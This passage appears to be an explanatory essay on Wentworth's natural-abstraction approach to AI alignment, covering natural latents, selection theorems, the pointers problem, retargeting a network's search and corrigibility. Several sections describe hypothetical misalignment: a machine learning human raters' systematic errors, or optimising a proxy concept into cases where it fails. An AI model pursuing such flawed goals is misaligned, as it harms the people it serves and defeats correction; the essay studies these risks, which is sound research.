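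The agent foundations researcher Alex Altair suggested a more gradual version. A small change in an agent's goals might change its concepts only slightly, while a large change in concepts might require a goal so complicated that few agents would have it. Concepts could then depend on goals and still be natural in a useful sense. Proving this would require a way to measure the distance between two goals and between two sets of concepts, and the essay's author had found no work that provided one.

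The theorems answer the objection that different goals lead to untranslatable concepts, provided the agents predict the same variables, divided in the same way. They also answer the objection about different senses when a latent is strongly redundant across everything the different sensors detect. They don't show that an agent will predict those variables, or that two agents will divide the world in the same way.

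Researchers can test how much the division matters in a particular case. In the weather experiment, they could group the readings by region, then by type of instrument, then at random, and estimate how well a storm's position satisfies the conditions for each grouping. If it did well under every grouping, the critic would have to show that the observers' choices had produced the concept in some other way. If it did well only when the readings were grouped by region, the researchers would have to explain why a mind that had never seen a map would group them that way.

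## From general structure to the concepts of agent, goal and value

Alignment researchers don't start with a clear idea of what "agent", "goal" and "value" mean, as meteorologists did with storms long before anyone asked whether a storm was a natural concept. Wentworth wants to approach these concepts indirectly, by working out what form natural concepts take in general, developing a way to find them in the world and in minds, and then looking for these three among the results.

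In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth describes the scheme that theorists tend to try first: define an agent, find a part of the world that fits the definition, infer its goal from what it does, and build a machine that pursues that goal. He once tested a very simplified version on *E. coli*. He took equations that describe how the bacterium finds food and searched them for a simple, embedded probabilistic model of the world. The search was easy to compute, but the answer was extremely unstable because the equations did not determine which model the bacterium contained.

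Wentworth concluded that the obvious definitions omit constraints that people rely on without noticing. People expect the variables in an agent's model to correspond to real things around it. They also expect an agent to be a recognisable object. Stating either constraint requires an account of which variables and objects are natural.

### Bacteria and markets

Wentworth explained on AXRP that the bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar is rising, and stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction when the concentration is falling. This behaviour is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. Measurements at a bacterium's scale are very noisy, so it has to track the trend over time. Its sensors return to their baseline when the concentration stays constant, so they register changes in concentration.

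Wentworth wants a procedure that would start from a creature's chemistry and produce the biologists' description of it as looking for sugar. The procedure would also have to find the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, which physics does not define. He suggests that an agent is itself an abstraction and that its boundary is the boundary of the abstraction, where a limited amount of information passes between the inside and the outside.

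Financial markets raise a problem for another part of the usual definition, the idea that an agent maximises a single measure of value. Wentworth told AXRP that a numerical counterexample would be messy, but a stylised one is simple. Suppose one investor always keeps three-quarters of her wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google, and another does the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each company. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If the first investor owns five-sixths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no single measure of value over those holdings can explain both prices.

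Markets don't fit the theorems about unexploitable agents, and Wentworth treats this as evidence about ideal agents as well as real ones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make markets a model of the best possible agent. After talking to Soares, Wentworth accepted that capable reasoners would take deals that an ordinary market refuses.

Wentworth expects to have to define agency together with goals, world models and optimisation, as Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together. Newton could tell that he had the right concepts because a relation as simple as F = ma held between them, and Wentworth expects similarly simple relations between his. He told AXRP that the theory of abstraction was already helping him, because he had begun to think of agents as systems that optimise things far away. Such a system can influence distant things only through the information that survives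 over that distance, so its goals must concern abstractions, unlike those of the player in the 36-pixel game.

### What selection favours

Bacteria, traders and neural networks have all been selected for performance. Wentworth uses the term "selection theorem" for any result about the structure that such selection tends to produce. The theorems about unexploitable agents are one attempt at such a result. Selection should remove systems that waste resources, and a system that wastes nothing is supposed to have a single measure of value. The market shows that inferring a single measure of value from the absence of waste requires further assumptions.

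Another candidate is modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact much more within themselves than with each other. Organisms are highly modular, and work by Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, found something similar in neural networks. Researchers usually measure modularity by treating a network as a graph and counting connections. Wentworth considers this a stopgap and thinks a proper definition would measure the information flowing between parts. He told AXRP that a theorem based on the wrong definition would need a lot of assumptions to prove very little.

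Selection theorems concern the inside of a system, while theorems about natural latents concern the world outside it. The internal and external structures need separate definitions, because otherwise the claim that a mind's internal divisions reflect the world's would be true by definition. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes a hoped-for "grand theorem" that certain structures in a selected system come to match natural abstractions in its environment. With such a theorem, researchers would know which parts of a network to read as concepts. To build what Wentworth calls a pragmascope, they could then train a network on some environment, find the structures the theorem identifies, and translate them into a form people understand. They could define "a thing that copies itself", for instance, by looking at what many different trained minds treat as a copy.

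By 2023 Wentworth thought that singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a model's possible settings affects what it learns, had the right picture for this half of the work. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) objects that the theory's basic form describes a learner that compares every possible setting at once, whereas real training moves in small steps from its current settings. For example, a solution might have 1,000 parts, with each further part that has to be right at the same moment doubling the search time. Finding it takes around 10^301 steps if it helps only when complete, but about 2 × 10^16 if it can be learned in 20 chunks of 50 parts, each useful by itself. The reader hadn't worked out the mathematics in detail, but the objection matters for goals because a tidy internal goal might be the best design for a network and still never appear if no series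 of small improvements leads to it.

### An illustration: when is a goal a natural latent?

An invented example shows what the conditions for natural latents would require of a goal. A factory makes maze-running machines that look alike, but half of them head for a coin and half for the exit. An observer watches one machine in two separate sets of mazes. X1 is everything that happens in the first set, including the layouts, and X2 is the same for the second. The candidate latent is the machine's goal, which is 1 bit of information.

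The goal must account for every connection between the two records (mediation) and be recoverable from either record alone (redundancy). The table shows four versions of the example.

| Version | Mediation error of the goal (bits) | Larger redundancy error of the goal (bits) | The actual natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and exit always apart | 0 | 0 | The goal |
| Half the machines are also fast, half slow | 1 | 0 | Goal and speed together |
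| Coin always at the exit in the first set | 0 | 1 | A constant |
| Half the machines mistake coins for exits and exits for coins | 1 | 1 | Where the machine actually heads |

In the second version, a shared ability links the two records, so someone who knows only the goal can still learn the machine's speed in one record from its speed in the other. A shared belief can cause the same failure. In the third version, both goals fit the first record equally well.

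That last problem often shrinks with more data. If each maze has a 90% chance of having the coin at the exit, the average uncertainty about the goal is 0.9 bits after one maze, 0.35 bits after ten and about 0.005 bits after fifty.

Observing the machine in more mazes doesn't help in the fourth version. A machine that runs to the coin may want the coin and see correctly, or it may want the exit and confuse the two. The observer can predict it perfectly without finding out which is true. Wentworth's search for a model inside *E. coli* left a similar ambiguity. His proposed constraint would remove it here by requiring the machine's "coin" to correspond to actual coins, which leaves only the first reading.

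Meeting the conditions for a natural latent isn't enough to make something a goal. If a ball rolls through two valleys, its weight and bounciness may well be a natural latent between its two paths, though the ball isn't trying to do anything. The conditions can show that a proposed goal is well defined and that other observers must be able to express it, but they don't distinguish a goal from any other lasting property. A definition of agency would therefore have to add something.

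### What condensation adds

Suppose the observer also has a third record, made up only of photographs of where the machine stopped in other mazes, which show its goal but not its speed. In the version with fast and slow machines, the perfect condensation now has a latent for the goal, whose scope is all three records, and one for speed, whose scope is only two. By Eisenstat's theorem, anyone else who condenses the three records perfectly will have the same widest latent, up to relabelling. Condensation can therefore separate a goal from an ability if somebody chooses situations in which only one of them makes a difference. A belief that affected all three records would still share a latent with the goal.

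Demski's account of relevance suggests why an agent would organise its own knowledge in this way. Someone can tell whether a number is negative by looking for a minus sign, and a librarian can fetch one book without searching the building, but judging the mood at a party requires combining many scattered cues. Demski compares a latent's scope to an entry in a card catalogue, which indicates when the latent is worth fetching. A mind that can consider only a few things at once needs such a catalogue to find the facts that bear on a decision.

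He admits that condensation models practical relevance only crudely, and he would like a better account of how minds use the information they retrieve. This is a serious gap for a theory of agents, because condensation ignores how much computation thinking takes, and planning is much of what people mean by agency.

In *Condensation*, Demski proposes two applications to machine learning. The first is to condense a network's internal activations, treating them as the given variables, in the hope that the resulting latents will be easier to interpret. Kirchner's measurements on language models are similar, but he took words as the given variables and used the activations as a source of latents. The second application is to design new models whose structure resembles a condensation. A reader points out that some AI memory systems already store documents with tags or summaries, like the notebooks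 at the information desk, and that organising them by condensation could make retrieval quick and easy to inspect.

Neither proposal defines what a goal is. Condensing a network's activations might reveal a latent that is relevant to nearly all of its decisions, and that latent would be a reasonable place to look for a goal. But as the example of the ball shows, researchers would still need some way to recognise one.

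### Pointing a machine at a concept

The pointers problem is how to specify for a machine what the variables in people's values refer to. According to *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a machine that learns only from people's judgements will in effect treat a world with suffering as acceptable as long as people can't see the suffering.

Natural abstractions would solve part of this problem. If "happiness" names a natural latent, the machine's model contains enough information to express it. But someone still has to identify which of the machine's variables express it and then make the machine act on them, since a machine could understand human happiness perfectly and use that understanding only to predict what people will buy.

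The most optimistic proposal, which Wentworth calls alignment by default, is that ordinary training will accomplish both steps. If different minds converge on the same concepts, a network will probably acquire something close to the human concept of what people want, and rewarding good behaviour might then be enough to make that concept its goal. *The Plan − 2023 Version* repeats his earlier estimate that this has about a 10 per cent chance of working. He expects the network to acquire the concepts but doubts that the rewards will be enough.

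His main reason comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best explanation of their ratings includes those errors. A systematic error is like a machine's speed in the maze example. It links a rater's judgements across occasions, so a latent that accounts for all the connections between ratings has to combine the rater's values with the rater's errors. That combination may be a natural latent, which would make it easy for a machine to learn and dangerous for it to pursue.

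Wentworth argues that a machine's concept can be slightly inaccurate without causing disaster, provided the error is small in every situation. Suppose a stated goal never differs from the true goal by more than ε. The error can raise the score of the outcome the machine chooses by at most ε and lower the score of the best outcome by at most ε, so the choice falls at most 2ε short of the best. Disasters come from goals that fail completely in some situations. Wentworth's example is the Soviet nail factory that made useless tacks when planners counted its nails, and useless lumps of metal when they weighed them.

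The theorems about natural latents don't provide this kind of accuracy, because they only limit the average uncertainty about one concept given another, with each situation weighted by how likely it was when the concepts formed. If two concepts of a healthy forest agree 99 times in 100, a machine that strongly optimizes for one of them may bring about the case where they disagree. Using the theorems to choose a goal would require a bound that also holds in the unusual situations a powerful machine would create.

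### Redirecting a search

Wentworth would rather edit the machine than rely on rewards. His essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that the machine contains natural abstractions and a general-purpose search process that can work towards many targets. Researchers would find the search process and the machine's concept of the desired target, then make that concept the target of the search. He calls this retargeting the search.

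If the method worked, researchers would set the goal themselves, so nobody would need to worry that training had instilled a different one. They would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in a machine's concepts than "human values".

Much of the discussion of the essay is about whether capable machines contain such a search. One critic points out that a machine limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of its skill would lie in how it came up with them. Changing the target wouldn't change how it comes up with plans. Another reader gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which does search. If someone asked it to keep as many pawns as possible, most of its knowledge about winning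 would be useless, including its tables of solved endgames.

Wentworth answers that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the target. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, ignoring the walls, gives a quick estimate of how far away any destination is. A general search process could derive such shortcuts. He also observes that people redirect their own searches all the time. One office manager he knows has had to design a prototype office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and ship books abroad by Christmas. Much of that work consists of smaller searches within larger ones, and Wentworth would replace only the target of the outermost search.

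Critics of the 2025 update accept that people can take up a task for ten minutes but doubt that an edit could give them a permanent goal. One critic imagines a mathematician alone on an island for 50 years, edited at the start to work on a single problem in number theory. To solve it, the mathematician must be free to ask which questions are worth pursuing, and will eventually ask why this problem is worth pursuing. An edit that prevented that question would probably damage the thinking needed to solve the problem. This critic thinks values are spread untidily through the whole mind, so there is no single place to insert a new goal.

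One reply in the same discussion is that people can plan for goals quite different from their own, and these plans are not much worse than their real ones. Planning ability, at least over short periods, therefore seems largely separate from goals. After a few hours' thought, the critic became slightly more optimistic about well-defined research problems but still thought human values were a much harder target. The island example is a good reason to doubt that a single edit would last, though a machine built around an explicit planner might be easier to edit than a person.

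The two sides also lacked a shared technical vocabulary. A commenter on *Highlights*, a digest of the debate, complains that nobody could refer to an agreed representation of human values or an agreed type of search process, as engineers could in a mature field. A theory of agent concepts is supposed to supply those terms.

### Are values natural concepts?

Everything so far assumes that the machine has a usable concept of what people value. A reader of the 2025 update doubts this for concepts that depend on how a mind is built, such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness. People may find these natural because they share a kind of brain. The reader adds that human values change as people learn and reflect, in ways that may also depend on that brain. An alternative target is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but a machine is unlikely to form that concept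 without being taught it, so the reader can't see how anyone would direct a search towards it.

The theory gives a partial reply. Love and humour affect songs, marriages, wills and advertising, so even a very different mind would have to account for them to predict human affairs, much as an alien would need a concept of money. But the theory guarantees agreement only on what can be learned from those effects. It doesn't settle how concepts like love and humour should apply to cases that have never occurred, and people would be relying on the machine to get those cases right.

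*The Pointer Resolution Problem* develops this objection with the story of an eighteenth-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. A modern listener can tell that the altruist cares about something real, but the word "soul" doesn't pick it out. A machine's concept of human values might be just as imprecise, because training makes a concept only as precise as the task requires. The machine might behave well at first. As it learned more, it would have to make the concept more precise, and it could do so in several ways. The essay suggests directing the machine at the target throughout training so that its understanding of the target improves along with its abilities. This would require people to specify the target well themselves.

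Corrigibility, a machine's willingness to accept correction, is another possible target. A machine that accepts correction gives people a chance to fix mistakes in its other goals. Whether corrigibility is a natural concept is an open question, which *The Plan − 2023 Version* leaves for after the grand theorem. Employees, soldiers and children often defer to others, but most do so only up to a point and for their own reasons. A concept learned from these examples might include those limits and reasons.

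"Agent" may not be a single natural concept either. *Decomposing Agency* questions the assumptions that AI agents form a natural class and that each will be an indivisible unit, like a person. Designers could build agents from components that each have some aspect of agency, such as a goal or a capacity to plan, without being agents themselves. If they do, a concept drawn from studying bacteria and people might fit future machines badly. Markets are therefore a useful addition to Wentworth's examples, because their parts have goals that the whole need not share.

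In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They found that it had no account of how a mind represents its abstractions. This gap directly affects these uses, because nobody can edit a concept in a network without knowing how the network represents it. Natural latents filled other gaps they found, but not this one.

### Where the plan stands

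Wentworth starts so far from practical applications because he doesn't expect gradual improvement of existing methods to be enough. In the original version of his plan, he compared this approach to trying to reach the moon by building gliders that fly further and further. He still thinks engineering matters, because failed attempts to build amplifiers gave physicists their first decent understanding of semiconductors. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) reports that natural latents had largely solved the problem of approximation, and that he and Lorell had turned to closing the gap between theory and practice. They intended to build a product and learn from its users.

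A year later their main aim was to find the next piece of theory. The 2025 update, the latest statement of the plan, describes natural latents as a "foothold" and the search for another as "wide open, very exploratory". It credits natural latents with the translation theorems and some success in dividing a summary into parts, such as the separate wires and transistors of a circuit. It also lists several gaps besides the missing laws that connect high-level variables. Wentworth and Lorell don't know why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines, whether every natural description can take that form, or what representations are natural. They also can't efficiently generate a realistic small patch of a system from its high-level summary, because they would first have to generate a realistic boundary for the patch.

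For minds, the hope is to find general laws for how structure in the data becomes structure in a network, ideally one trained on images or video. With such laws, researchers could learn about the world by examining the network.

Wentworth is much less keen on shortcuts through language models. When asked how the theory might lead to safety applications, he replied that anyone trying to apply it directly to such models is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. He and Lorell aim to work out the core of a theory of agency before putting it into practice, possibly with help from AI. His remark doesn't rule out learning from language models, but it means he wouldn't count a match between features in two of them as a step towards defining a goal.

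None of this work has produced a definition of an agent, a goal or a value. The results so far concern the general form of concepts, and the examples that fit them best are gases, circuits, coins and dice. The first agent-like concept on Wentworth's list is a thing that reliably makes copies of itself, such as a bacterium. He wants a function that could detect and locate such a thing in a detailed physical simulation. He estimates that 80 per cent of that problem is defining what counts as a copy, since no two bacteria match atom for atom.
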